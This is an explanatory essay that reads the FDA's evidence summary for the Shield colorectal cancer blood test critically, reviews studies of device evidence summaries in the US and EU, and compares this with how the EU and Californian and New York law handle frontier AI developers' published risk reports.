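Shield is a blood test for colorectal cancer, made by the American company Guardant Health. Its SSED is good to practise on because the main results are simple counts of people. The FDA approved the test on 26 July 2024 for adults aged 45 or over at average risk of the disease. Guardant's laboratory checks a blood sample for DNA changes typical of a tumour and reports a positive or negative result. Anyone with a positive result should have a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.

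Colonoscopy can also prevent cancer, because the doctor can remove growths before they turn malignant. The most worrying growths are advanced adenomas, which are large or look abnormal under a microscope. They turn into cancer at a rate of up to 5% a year, according to the FDA's (2024) briefing for its advisory panel.

It matters which document a reader opens first. FDA's *Shield*, the agency's public approval page, reports that the test detects colorectal cancer 83% of the time, but not how many adenomas it misses. The SSED, reproduced in Innolitics' *Shield*, has a precaution near the top that the test "does not detect 87% of precancerous lesions". Unlike most SSEDs, this one includes the warnings themselves.

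### Was there a control group?

In a trial of a treatment, a control group shows what happens to similar patients who don't get it. For example, the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) for Perclose ProGlide, a device that stitches a punctured artery closed, compares 50 patients randomly assigned to the device with 50 assigned to standard surgery. Three patients in the device group (6%) had major complications, against five in the surgery group. Without the surgery group, a reader couldn't tell whether 6% was a good result.

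A diagnostic test needs a different comparison. In Guardant's ECLIPSE trial, people gave blood and then had a colonoscopy, and the company compared each person's two results. Colonoscopy was the reference standard, meaning the company treated its result as correct. This is a sound way to measure accuracy, but it can't show whether people who use Shield live longer.

It also can't show how Shield compares with other screening tests, and the FDA states in the SSED that nobody has established this. The briefing has figures from an earlier study of two stool tests. Cologuard found 60 of 65 cancers and 42% of advanced adenomas. FIT, which tests for hidden blood, found 48 of 65 cancers and 24% of advanced adenomas. Shield found 54 of 65 cancers and 13% of advanced adenomas. Each study had so few cancers that chance could explain much of the difference in how many the tests found, but Shield looks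 clearly worse at finding advanced adenomas.

People normally repeat a screening test every few years, but ECLIPSE tested each participant only once. AgencyIQ's *AdComm votes in favor of new colorectal cancer screening test* reports that a panel member, Charity Morgan, asked why. Victoria Raymond of Guardant replied that the study was designed to measure the test's accuracy, as the FDA expects. That is a fair reason for the design, but the study doesn't show how well regular Shield testing would work.

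### How many of the people enrolled were in the analysis?

Guardant enrolled 24,876 people and based its main results on 7,861 of them, or 32%. The SSED accounts for the rest:

| Step | People left |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at 265 sites | 24,876 |
| Guardant set aside 1,999 people to develop the test | 22,877 |
| It left 10,179 people, chosen at random, untested | 12,698 |
| It removed people who were ineligible or had no valid colonoscopy or blood result | 10,297 |
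| It used 2,436 people, chosen at random, to set the test's cut-offs | 7,861 |

Most of the 68% loss is harmless. Random selection doesn't favour people on whom the test worked, and it is good practice to keep those who helped to develop a test out of the final analysis. The fourth step deserves a closer look because Guardant lost 2,401 people there for reasons other than random choice.

The number of excluded people who had cancer matters most. The table of cancers by age in the FDA's briefing adds up to 79 among people with a valid colonoscopy. Only 65 of the 79 were in the main analysis, so 14 had no usable blood result. If Shield had tested those 14 and missed them all, it would have found 54 of 79 cancers, or 68%. If it had found all 14, the figure would be 86%. The true figure is probably close to the published 83%, because a lost or spoiled blood sample usually has nothing to do with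 cancer, but readers should know that the published figure leaves out about one cancer in six.

### Did the company set its threshold for success beforehand?

It did for two of the three main results, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. For specificity, Guardant counted everyone with neither cancer nor an advanced adenoma.

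sensitivity = 54 ÷ 65 = 83.1%

specificity = 5,982 ÷ 6,680 = 89.6%

Another 65 people with cancer would probably have given a slightly different sensitivity. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The FDA used the Wilson formula, where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96:

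(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The test detected 54 of 65 cancers, which gives an interval for sensitivity of 72.2% to 90.3%. The interval for specificity is much narrower, at 88.8% to 90.3%, because it is based on about 100 times as many people.

Guardant's goals were for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 65% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity, and Shield met both. Readers should also ask how demanding the goals were. By the same formula, Shield would have met the sensitivity goal if it had found only 50 of the 65 cancers (77%), but not if it had found 49.

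The company set no goal for detecting advanced adenomas, so no result could count as a failure. The test detected 147 of 1,116, or 13.2%. When a summary gives a result without a threshold, it's worth asking whether anyone would have accepted that result as a goal in advance.

The test also changed during the trial. Guardant added a protein measurement in July 2021 and removed it in October 2022 because the protein was unstable in samples. In the SSED, the FDA states that the DNA part stayed the same. In the briefing, the FDA adds that Guardant changed the cut-offs (the scores above which a result counts as positive) after it began testing the trial's samples.

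This is a reason for caution, because a company that picks its cut-offs after seeing the results can make almost any test look better. Guardant fixed the final version before it unblinded the colonoscopy results. It must have known something about the 2,436 people it used to set the cut-offs, since none of them had cancer or advanced adenomas, but it left them out of the main analysis. The FDA found that including them made no difference. That is fairly reassuring, though readers have to trust the FDA's check.

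### What did the test miss, and how often was it wrong?

Shield missed 11 cancers. Ten were at stage I, the earliest and most treatable stage, and doctors hadn't recorded the stage of the other. The test found all 41 cancers known to be at stages II to IV, but only 12 of the 22 at stage I. It found none of the six cancers smaller than 10 mm.

The precaution in the SSED gives the stage I detection rate as "55%-65%". The confidence interval for 12 out of 22 is 35% to 73%, so the quoted range is not the margin of error. For the share of adenomas that Shield misses, the precaution gives 87% and a later limitation gives "as many as 88.7%". Both figures come from the same 1,116 people. The observed result is 87%, and 88.7% is the upper end of its confidence interval.

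Someone who tests positive will want to know how likely they are to have cancer. In the analysis, 54 of the 899 people who tested positive had cancer. That 6.0% is about twice the true probability, because Guardant included every person with cancer it could but only some of the people without it, which made cancer about twice as common in the analysis as among the people enrolled.

The correct calculation uses the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease when they take the test. The FDA estimated it from everyone who had a valid colonoscopy and adjusted it to the ages of Americans over 45, which gave 0.42%. The same adjustment lowers the sensitivity slightly, to 80.8%, and 11.1% of people would test positive.

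share of positive results that are cancer = (0.808 × 0.0042) ÷ 0.111 ≈ 3.1%

It is easier to see what this means with 10,000 people, using the FDA's adjusted figures:

| | Cancer | Advanced adenoma | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 134 | 942 | 1,110 |
| Negative | 8 | 894 | 7,988 | 8,890 |
| Total | 42 | 1,028 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Of the people who test positive with Shield, about 1 in 32 has cancer, and 85% have neither cancer nor an advanced adenoma. A low proportion of true positives is normal when a disease is rare, and many of these people were due a colonoscopy anyway, so this isn't a serious criticism of the test.

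The SSED gives a negative predictive value of 99.9% for cancer, meaning that 99.9% of people who test negative don't have it. But a laboratory that reported everyone as negative, without testing any samples, would still be right 99.6% of the time. Panel members made a similar point, according to the FDA's *Brief Summary of the Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel* (2024). It is more useful to know that 894 people, one in ten of those who test negative, have an advanced adenoma and may believe that they are fine.

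Whether Shield helps therefore depends on what people would have done without it. About a third of Americans who should be screened aren't. If all 10,000 people in the table would otherwise have had no test, Shield finds 34 cancers that might have gone unnoticed. If they would all have had colonoscopies, Shield misses 8 cancers and 894 advanced adenomas, most of which a doctor could have found and removed.

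The laboratory tests, which readers often skip, also show that the same blood sample can give different results. Guardant ran samples many times, and one from a cancer patient came out positive in 7 of 12 runs. This happens when a score is close to a cut-off. On each of the test's two scores, about 15% of the people in the trial fell in a range where repeat runs agreed less than 95% of the time.

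### For whom was there too little data?

The trial had nearly 8,000 people in its main analysis, but sensitivity depends only on the 65 with cancer, and dividing them into groups leaves few in each. Four were under 50, and Shield detected cancer in three of them. The confidence interval for that sensitivity is 30% to 95%, so the trial provides almost no evidence of how well the test finds cancer in people in their late forties. Ten of the 65 were Black, four were Asian and none were American Indian.

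The FDA found no statistically significant difference in sensitivity between age groups, but the trial included only 17 cancers among people under 60, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The agency also told the panel that it had sensitivity figures "across age groups, racial/ethnic groups, and in both men and women", but some of those figures come from only a handful of people.

False positives are easier to study because so many people don't have cancer. Specificity fell from 95.5% in people under 50 to 80.9% in those aged 70 to 79. In that older group, about 1 in 5 people would test positive, and only about 1 in 45 of those who tested positive would have cancer. A 75-year-old would learn little about this from the overall specificity of 89.6%.

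The biggest gap in the evidence is how well Shield works in people who refuse a colonoscopy, who have the most to gain from a blood test. Everyone in ECLIPSE had agreed to have a colonoscopy, since it was the trial's reference standard, and the FDA told the panel that the trial couldn't determine how Shield performs in people who refuse one. The chemistry probably works the same way for them, but their cancers may be more advanced, and some may also refuse the colonoscopy needed after a positive result.

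### How did the panel vote, and how did the FDA respond?

The panel met on 23 May 2024 and voted 8–1 that Shield was safe, 6–3 that it was effective and 7–2 that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA approved the test two months later, in line with all three votes. The 6–3 vote is the one to look into, because a third of the experts weren't convinced that the test was effective enough for the proposed use.

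Much of the discussion was about whether Shield should be a first choice or only for people who decline other tests. Some members worried about missed adenomas and stage I cancers, while others pointed out that doctors already use FIT, and that Shield's performance was within the range of the stool tests. The FDA approved it for anyone at average risk, as Guardant had asked, but added conditions. Comparing the briefing and the panel summary with the approved documents shows how far it took the panel's advice:

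| What panel members wanted | What the approved documents contain |
|---|---|
| Clear labelling about adenomas and stage I cancer | A precaution with percentages, straight after the intended use |
| A statement in the intended use itself that the test can't find adenomas (one suggestion) | No such statement there |
| A study of repeat testing after approval | A study of a second round of testing |
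| Data on several different intervals between tests | One follow-up point, at three years |

The labelling changed the most. Guardant had proposed nine precautions and limitations, including one that Shield had "limited ability for the detection of advanced adenomas", but none gave an error rate. The approved list has 16 limitations, many with figures, such as that 17 in 100 people with cancer will get a negative result. Guardant Health's *Shield Instructions For Use* has the same precaution as the SSED, so doctors who read the instructions should see it.

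The new study is a weaker response. The FDA approved its protocol on 20 September 2024, according to Beudamed's *P230009 S001*, a copy of the agency's record. DecenTrialz's *Shield Post-Approval Study Protocol*, a registry entry updated in March 2026, gives a target of 3,375 participants. At a prevalence of 0.42%, about 14 of them would have cancer, but the number will probably be lower because they will all have been tested once already. Guardant plans to add data from ordinary medical practice, which may help. Without those data, the study will provide more information about false positives than about missed cancers. It is due to last about five years.

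Readers won't always have a panel's views to compare. In July 2026 the FDA approved SimpleScreen CRC, Freenome's blood test for the same cancer. In the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2026) for that test, the entry for the panel's recommendation is "None".

### What a reader still can't find out

An unusual amount of material from the panel meeting is public, including a 70-page briefing from Guardant Health itself, and the SSED is worth checking against it. The SSED's marketing history, for example, is a single sentence stating that Shield "has not been marketed as an IVD", or in vitro diagnostic, in any country. The FDA's briefing shows that Guardant had been selling an earlier version in the United States since May 2022 as a laboratory-developed test, a different legal category. The SSED's sentence is accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that nobody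 had used the test before.

Even with all these documents, outsiders don't have the results for each patient. They can't see whether the missed cancers scored just below the cut-offs, so they can't tell whether a small adjustment could have caught them. They can't work out how many cancers a different cut-off would have found, or how many false positives it would have produced. They also can't find out why 14 people with cancer had no usable blood result.

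The public documents also don't show what the FDA asked Guardant, how Guardant first answered, or whether any reviewer remained unconvinced. Guardant submitted its application on 10 March 2023, and the review took more than 16 months, partly because of the panel meeting. The FDA also examined extra analyses of the changes made during the trial, so it was presumably concerned about those changes.

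The company's draft of the SSED isn't public either. Readers can compare the proposed and approved labelling only because the FDA put the proposal in its briefing. Without the SSED draft, they can't tell whether Guardant or the FDA wrote the sentence about marketing history, or whether an earlier version mentioned that the test was already on sale. A request for the FDA's correspondence with Guardant might answer both questions.

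## What studies have found about the summaries

Researchers have used SSEDs as data since at least 2009, mostly to judge the trials behind heart devices. SSCPs are newer and had no working public database until 2026, so most of what is known about European evidence comes from other sources.

A study of an SSED or SSCP can examine whether people can get the document, whether it describes the evidence completely and faithfully, or whether anyone uses it. These are separate questions, because an SSED can be easy to download and accurate but have no readers.

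### Whether people can get the summaries

For many American devices, the FDA's documents are the only public account of the trials. Chang, Dhruva and colleagues (2015), in *Selective reporting in trials of high risk cardiovascular devices*, looked up every cardiovascular device that received a PMA from 2000 to 2010. The FDA's documents on these 106 devices contained 177 studies. The researchers searched Medline, a large index of medical journals, for an article on each study. By 1 January 2013 they could find one for only 86 of the studies (49%).

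Those 86 articles covered 60 devices. For the other 46 devices, none of the trials that the FDA listed appeared in journals. The articles came out 6.5 months after approval on average, and one came out seven and a half years after. Doctors can use a device as soon as the FDA approves it, so the SSED may be the only report on its trials that they can read for a while.

Some of the missing articles probably came out later, since articles on devices approved at the end of 2010 had only about two years to be published before the count. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found estimates from 20% to 51% for the share of these heart-device studies that stayed unpublished. Chang's figure is at the top of that range.

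Before the MDR, Europe had no public summary to search. CORE-MD, a project that the EU funded to advise regulators on clinical evidence, had to reconstruct the evidence from published papers instead. Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, give the results for 641 studies of 114 devices:

| | Heart and circulation | Orthopaedics | Diabetes |
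|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 71 | 30 | 13 |
| Randomised trials, as a share of studies | 19% | 9% | 29% |
| Already published when the device was approved | 9% | 0% | 18% |

For the orthopaedic implants, the median time from the first patient's enrolment to the first published study was ten years.

To find even this much evidence on the heart devices, the reviewers screened 44,774 papers and kept 264 studies. If each device had had an SSCP, they could have started with 71 documents and used the journals to check them. They found no published report, from before or after approval, for 30% of the heart devices, according to CORE-MD's *Lack of published evidence for high risk medical devices in Europe*.

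These devices reached the market under the old directives, so the figures describe the problem that the SSCP is supposed to fix and don't show whether it has. CORE-MD also warns that publishing an SSCP doesn't relieve manufacturers and investigators of the responsibility to publish full results in journals.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the publicly available SSCPs, or a study that scores a sample for readability or checks how many give usable trial results. The European Commission's figure of 7,252 summaries is only an estimate. Its 2025 evaluation of the MDR came too early to help much, because it covers April 2017 to December 2024, with some data from 2025, and the relevant parts of EUDAMED became mandatory only in May 2026.

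Clinical investigation reports, which each give the full account of a single trial, should also become public under the MDR. In June 2026 BioMed Alliance found only four on CIRCABC, the file-sharing site that the Commission uses while the EUDAMED module is unfinished, although national regulators receive more than 1,300 applications to run trials each year.

A compliance rate would compare the four reports with the number of completed trials, which BioMed Alliance doesn't give. Companies apply before a trial and report after it, so the 1,300 applications include trials that are still running or never finished. But the rules have applied since 2021, and far more than four trials have presumably ended since then. For now, a doctor who wants more detail than the SSCP gives can't count on finding the full report.

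### What SSEDs reveal about the trials

In 2009, Sanket Dhruva, Lisa Bero and Rita Redberg published the best-known count of the studies behind PMA approvals. They examined 123 studies that supported the approval of 78 heart devices from 2000 to 2007. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a later systematic review, reports their results. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Used for US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zheng, Dhruva and Redberg, 2017) is a similar study of panel-track supplements for high-risk devices of all kinds.

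| | Heart devices, 2000–2007 | Panel-track supplements, 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 78 | 78 |
| Studies | 123 | 83 |
| Approvals based on a single study | About two-thirds | 91% |
| Patients per study | 308 (mean) | 185 (median) |
| Randomised studies | 27% | 45% |
| Blinded studies | 14% | 30% |
| Main endpoints compared with a control group | 52% | 38% |
| Main endpoints that were surrogates | 88% | 81% |

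A study is blinded when patients, doctors or the people assessing the results don't know who received which treatment. Blinding matters most for outcomes that involve judgement, such as pain. A surgeon who believes in a new implant may honestly see more improvement than there is.

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. For the lead of a heart device, one surrogate was whether the doctor managed to implant it. The device can't work without this, but it doesn't show that patients live longer or feel better. For a coronary stent, a common surrogate was whether doctors had to reopen the treated stretch of artery. This is closer to a real benefit, because patients want to avoid a second procedure. So the 88% includes some surrogates much better than others.

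Surrogate outcomes let companies run smaller trials, which cost much less and delay the device less. According to Fraser and colleagues, experts who advised EU regulators on coronary stents estimated that a study might need only 150 to 300 patients if it measured surrogate outcomes, but would typically need 1,500 to 3,000 if it measured clinical outcomes. Zheng's median of 185 patients is what one would expect from companies that mostly chose surrogates.

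Small studies can also miss rare harms, as the Essure trials could. A device that seriously injures one patient in 100 has about a 16% chance of injuring none of 185 patients who receive it. If it injures one in 1,000, the chance is about 83%. Half of the studies had fewer than 185 patients, and in a randomised trial only some of the patients get the device. The median follow-up was 180 days, too short to show how an implant holds up after several years. The FDA required a further study after approval for 29 of the 78 supplements (37%).

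Randomised trials may have become somewhat more common for heart devices. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covers 156 new heart devices from 2005 to 2020. Of the 165 trials in its analysis, 36% were randomised, compared with 27% in the older count. But the two study periods overlap, and the researchers may have selected trials differently.

Some devices don't need a randomised, blinded trial. It's hard to blind surgeons to which implant they are using, and sham surgery exposes patients to risk with no prospect of benefit. But randomised trials are feasible more often than these figures suggest. Fraser and colleagues cite a German study in which 57% of 122 applications for ethical approval of device trials were for randomised trials.

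Dhruva and Redberg also worked on the Chang study, so one small group produced much of the American evidence. This worries me less than it would otherwise, because the FDA's documents are public and anyone who doubts the counts can repeat them.

The same openness makes the FDA easy to criticise. Researchers can say that only 27% of the studies were randomised because the agency published enough about each study for them to count. In Europe, notified bodies' assessments are confidential, as Fraser and colleagues note, so outsiders couldn't do the same count for European certificates. The CORE-MD figure for heart devices is lower, at 19%, but it comes only from published studies, including ones done after approval, so it doesn't prove that European devices had weaker evidence than American ones. Critics should take into account that a regulator can look worse by disclosing more.

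### What SSEDs leave out

Zheng and colleagues also found that the summaries didn't report age for all enrolled patients in 33 of the 83 studies (40%), or sex in 25 (30%). Without these figures, a reviewer can't properly compare the enrolled patients with American patients, as the FDA's template now requires. Some summaries may have described only the patients in the final analysis, which is better than nothing but doesn't show who dropped out.

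Another gap concerns doctors who are learning to use a device. In some trials, each doctor first treats a few "training" patients. Chen and colleagues, whose work is also in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, found such patients in 20 of the 123 heart-device studies (16%), and all 20 studies excluded them. This is sensible, because the company wants to test the device and not the doctor's first attempts. But after approval most doctors will be beginners with the device, and their early patients may do worse than the trial suggested. A reader can look for the training patients in the SSED and ask what happened to them.

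Neither finding shows whether SSEDs are faithful to the full file. Checking that would require comparing the published summaries with the companies' data, which no outside researcher seems to have done on any significant scale.

### Where the journals tell a different story

The second half of the Chang study comes closest to such a test. Chang and colleagues compared the journal and FDA accounts of the 86 studies that had been published in journals. In 22 of them (26%), the two accounts gave different numbers of enrolled patients.

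They then tracked the primary endpoints, the outcomes that a trial's designers choose as its main test. If a trial measures ten outcomes, one may well look good by luck, so it matters which one the company named as the main test in advance. The FDA documents had 152 primary endpoints. In the articles, 91 of these (60%) were still called primary, three were called secondary, 43 had no label and 15 were missing.

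MDedge's *Cardiovascular devices what FDA summaries might not say* reports that the researchers called this "rebranding" of endpoints, a way to change the emphasis of the findings. That's a reasonable suspicion for the 15 missing endpoints. An unlabeled endpoint may just be careless writing, but readers of the article still can't tell what the trial was supposed to prove.

The results themselves matched better:

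| Result in the article, compared with the FDA's version | Primary endpoints |
|---|---|
| Identical | 69 (45%) |
| Similar | 35 (23%) |
| Substantially different | 17 (11%) |
| Impossible to compare | 31 (20%) |

Of the 121 results that the researchers could compare, 104 (86%) were identical or similar, so the typical article wasn't badly wrong about its main result. But a doctor can't tell from an article alone whether its main result is one of the other 17.

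A mismatch between an SSED and a journal article doesn't show which is right. The FDA's reviewers had the full file, which is a good reason to trust the SSED more. But the article might include patients who came back after the FDA's cut-off date, or correct a mistake. And since both usually rely on data from the same company, an error in those data would appear in both and count as a match.

The comparison does establish that the SSED adds something even when a trial has been published. It publicly records the main endpoint and result as they stood at approval, so an author who later emphasises something else risks being caught, though that risk was fairly small until Chang and colleagues checked.

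### Devices that contain AI

Most medical devices that contain AI have neither an SSED nor an SSCP. In the United States, most go through 510(k), which doesn't require an SSED. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that most in Europe fall outside the scope of the SSCP. EUDAMED records whether a device is software but not whether it uses AI, so it is hard even to list the devices that do.

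Studies of "FDA summaries" for AI devices tend to group all the review routes together, which affects how to read their findings. For example, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers every device on the FDA's list of AI products up to 31 August 2024, using information from the agency's website and the attached summary reports. RAPS (2025) reports that there were 903 devices, including some that came through De Novo and PMA as well as 510(k).

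George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues wanted to know whether the evidence for these AI devices would apply elsewhere. They warn that a device may work less well in a country whose patients differ from those the company used to develop and test it. To judge this, a hospital needs to know who those patients were, so a summary should describe them.

So few PMA devices are on the list, though, that an average across all 903 devices is nearly an average of 510(k) documents. If those documents turn out to contain little detail, that is a criticism of the clearance route and of what companies choose to write, not evidence that the FDA writes poor SSEDs. Assessing the SSEDs would require a separate analysis of the PMA devices, which wouldn't take long.

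In a larger study from August 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues looked beyond the FDA's documents for registered trials and journal articles on 1,357 AI devices, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). They could link only 2.5% of the devices, about 34, to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Only three devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that 73.5% of the trials they found had fewer than 500 patients.

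A device with no registered trial may still have good evidence of accuracy. For example, a company can test X-ray software on thousands of stored images without enrolling any patients. This shows whether the software can spot a fracture, but not whether patients recover better when a hospital uses it.

The researchers say that missing public evidence doesn't prove the FDA is failing, because the agency also receives information that clinicians can't see, such as manufacturers' reports and MAUDE. MAUDE is a poor example, since it's the public database that held the thousands of reports about Essure. The point still holds for the rest of the file. For a 510(k) device, an outsider can't tell whether the FDA saw strong evidence that stayed confidential or never saw any.

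There is less evidence from Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public information on 14 CE-marked AI products for radiology, and the scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Most products had no public information on how the company collected its training data or whom the data described, and four had no published results from validation studies.

The sample was small, but although all fourteen products had met the same kind of legal requirements, one company's disclosure scored nearly ten times as high as another's. When the law doesn't specify what to publish, the quality of disclosure seems to depend a lot on the company.

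### Who uses the summaries

Researchers are the group that demonstrably uses SSEDs. The studies of heart devices, panel-track supplements and journal articles all rely on the FDA's public documents, as do many studies of how devices change after approval.

Other experts who might be expected to use the summaries often don't. Systematic reviews pull together all the studies on a treatment, and doctors' guidelines increasingly rely on them. These reviews seldom include documents from regulators, according to MDedge's account of Chang's study. Half of the trials in that study weren't published in journals, so a guideline could be based on the published half and miss the others, which were available on the FDA's website.

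Public payers should also have an interest in reading the summaries. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* (Hulstaert, Pouppez and colleagues, 2023) examined companies' requests in 2018 and 2019 for Belgium's public health insurer to pay for 18 new high-risk devices. The evidence behind the CE marking was confidential, and the study used the insurer's assessments of the companies' applications. Companies claimed the highest level of added benefit for 12 of the devices. Only seven of the 18 assessments included a randomised trial of the device itself, so at least five of those 12 claims had no such trial in their assessments. Four applications had no data beyond one year.

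An insurer in the same position today could read the SSCP, which should cover unfavourable trials and compare the device with the alternatives. Hulstaert and colleagues expect it to improve openness only "to a certain extent", because the data behind it stay confidential. They also point out that the MDR doesn't require companies to compare a new device directly with standard care, so there may be no such trial for the summary to report.

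No study appears to have measured how many doctors and patients open an SSED or an SSCP, whether they understand it, or whether it changes their decisions. Some evidence suggests that they are badly served. In *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, FDA staff concede that much of the device information on the agency's website comes from manufacturers or is aimed at them. People at an FDA workshop had suggested that both the level of detail and the way the information is delivered may be inadequate for helping others make decisions. The staff propose graphics and plain-language summaries, neither of which is part of an SSED.

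The European Patients' Forum's *Patient perspectives on implementation challenges of EU medical devices regulations* reports survey respondents' concerns about whether the system can respond to incidents and keep patients adequately informed. These concerns suggest that patients want better information, but they don't show that patients would look for it in an SSCP, which most have probably never heard of. BioMed Alliance wants a direct link or QR code to the summary on the label or in the instructions, because some people may have trouble navigating EUDAMED. Counting QR code scans would also make readership easier to measure.

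The summaries could be useful even if few people read them. Dhruva and colleagues reviewed FDA documents covering 123 studies, which few doctors have read, and published their results in a medical journal that many doctors read. A company may also write more carefully if it knows that a researcher or a competitor could go through the text, which is plausible but a guess.

The lay section of the SSCP is harder to defend in this way because researchers don't need it. Its value depends on whether patients read it and learn from it. The Commission wants to drop it to save money and BioMed Alliance wants to keep it, but neither can point to a study of its readers.

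### Whether checking improves the text

No study has measured whether rewriting by the FDA or validation by notified bodies makes the summaries more honest. This is surprising, because both systems rely heavily on the assumption that it does.

The best evidence comes from people who have done the checking. Al-Faruque (2022), in *Euro Convergence*, reports a conference talk by Rachel Gibbs, a consultant who used to be an auditor at the notified body BSI. Gibbs listed faults that kept coming up in companies' drafts. Some were trivial, such as missing photographs. Others would mislead a reader:

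- marketing material in the text
- figures that didn't match the clinical evaluation report or the instructions for use
- risks with no indication of how often or when they occur
- missing results that were unfavourable to the device.

Gibbs added that auditors can easily spot the last kind because they have already read the clinical evaluation report and know which data should be there. This is a good argument for having whoever checks the file also check the summary.

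Gibbs's account is still one expert's experience, without numbers, and it covers only the faults that auditors notice. The FDA's 2008 complaints about one-sided company drafts have the same weakness. Both show that unchecked drafts can be bad, but not how good the checked versions are.

Reviewers also lack an agreed standard for the evidence. The MDR requires "sufficient" clinical evidence but does not define how much is sufficient. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* includes an interview study in which a consultant, asked when clinical evidence is sufficient, answered "no one knows". Reviewers can still check that a summary reports a weak trial accurately, but they will find it harder to insist that the company call the trial weak.

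The Commission publishes the opinions of the expert panels that review notified bodies' assessments of certain high-risk devices. BioMed Alliance says that the panels found serious deficiencies in the evidence for most of the devices, and that all of them got their CE marking anyway. A researcher could test whether validation catches important omissions by checking whether each device's SSCP mentions the problems the panel found. If the panel wrote that follow-up was too short and the SSCP doesn't mention it, an important omission got through validation.

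Another study could use the SSCPs of class IIa implants, many of which can appear before a notified body has checked them. It could compare checked and unchecked summaries from the same company, counting missing frequencies, vague words such as "rare", and results that don't match the published trials. Notified bodies may choose to check riskier products first, which could skew the comparison. It would be better to save a copy of each summary before it is checked and see what changes afterward.

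Companies' drafts would serve the same purpose for SSEDs. The European study is more urgent, because the proposed reform would end separate validation.

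## What frontier AI developers publish and who checks it

The largest AI developers now each write and publish their own account of how dangerous their models might be. Some regulators receive the full, confidential version, and outside evaluators have read parts of it. But as of December 2026, none of the main laws requires anyone to compare the public version with the confidential one, which a notified body does for medical devices when it validates an SSCP.

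Most of these documents are either frameworks or reports. In a framework, the company explains how it will test its models and what it will do if the results are bad. A model report, often called a system card or transparency report, gives the results for one model. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of several models together.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes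 effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Summaries of the framework and of model reports | The framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Much the same as in California |
| What may be withheld | Details that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Much the same as in California |
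| Who holds the full version | The developer and the EU's AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Who must compare the two versions | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

A company that signs the EU's Code gives its whole framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also submits the full model report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report explains which risks the company examined, how it tested for them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

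The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. This condition is a little like "if relevant" in the SSCP rules, since the company first decides whether it applies. The Code also generally requires independent outside evaluation of the model, but the evaluators don't have to check the summary.

The AI Office could check a company's public summary against the full version, as a notified body does, because it can read both. But the Code doesn't require it to approve the summary, and the penalties mostly cover what companies tell the Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Act has no separate penalty for misleading the public. If a company gave the AI Office a full account but left the worst result out of its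 summary, it would break the Code, but it isn't clear that it would break the Act.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

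The report must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require developers to use them. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

A developer that redacts a published document has to keep the unredacted text for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. This is better than the American device rules in one way, because an SSED doesn't show where the FDA left something out. But the transparency report only has to summarise the assessments, so a company can leave a bad result out of its summary without the redaction rule applying.

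The omission might still break another rule. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and they would first need some reason to suspect that the full assessment was different.

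The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for these companies. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so residents can't use it to request them. The state doesn't receive the full assessments, so it can't check the summaries against them either.

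The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol with almost no redactions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year. That office would be well suited to do the comparing, but nobody has assigned it that task.

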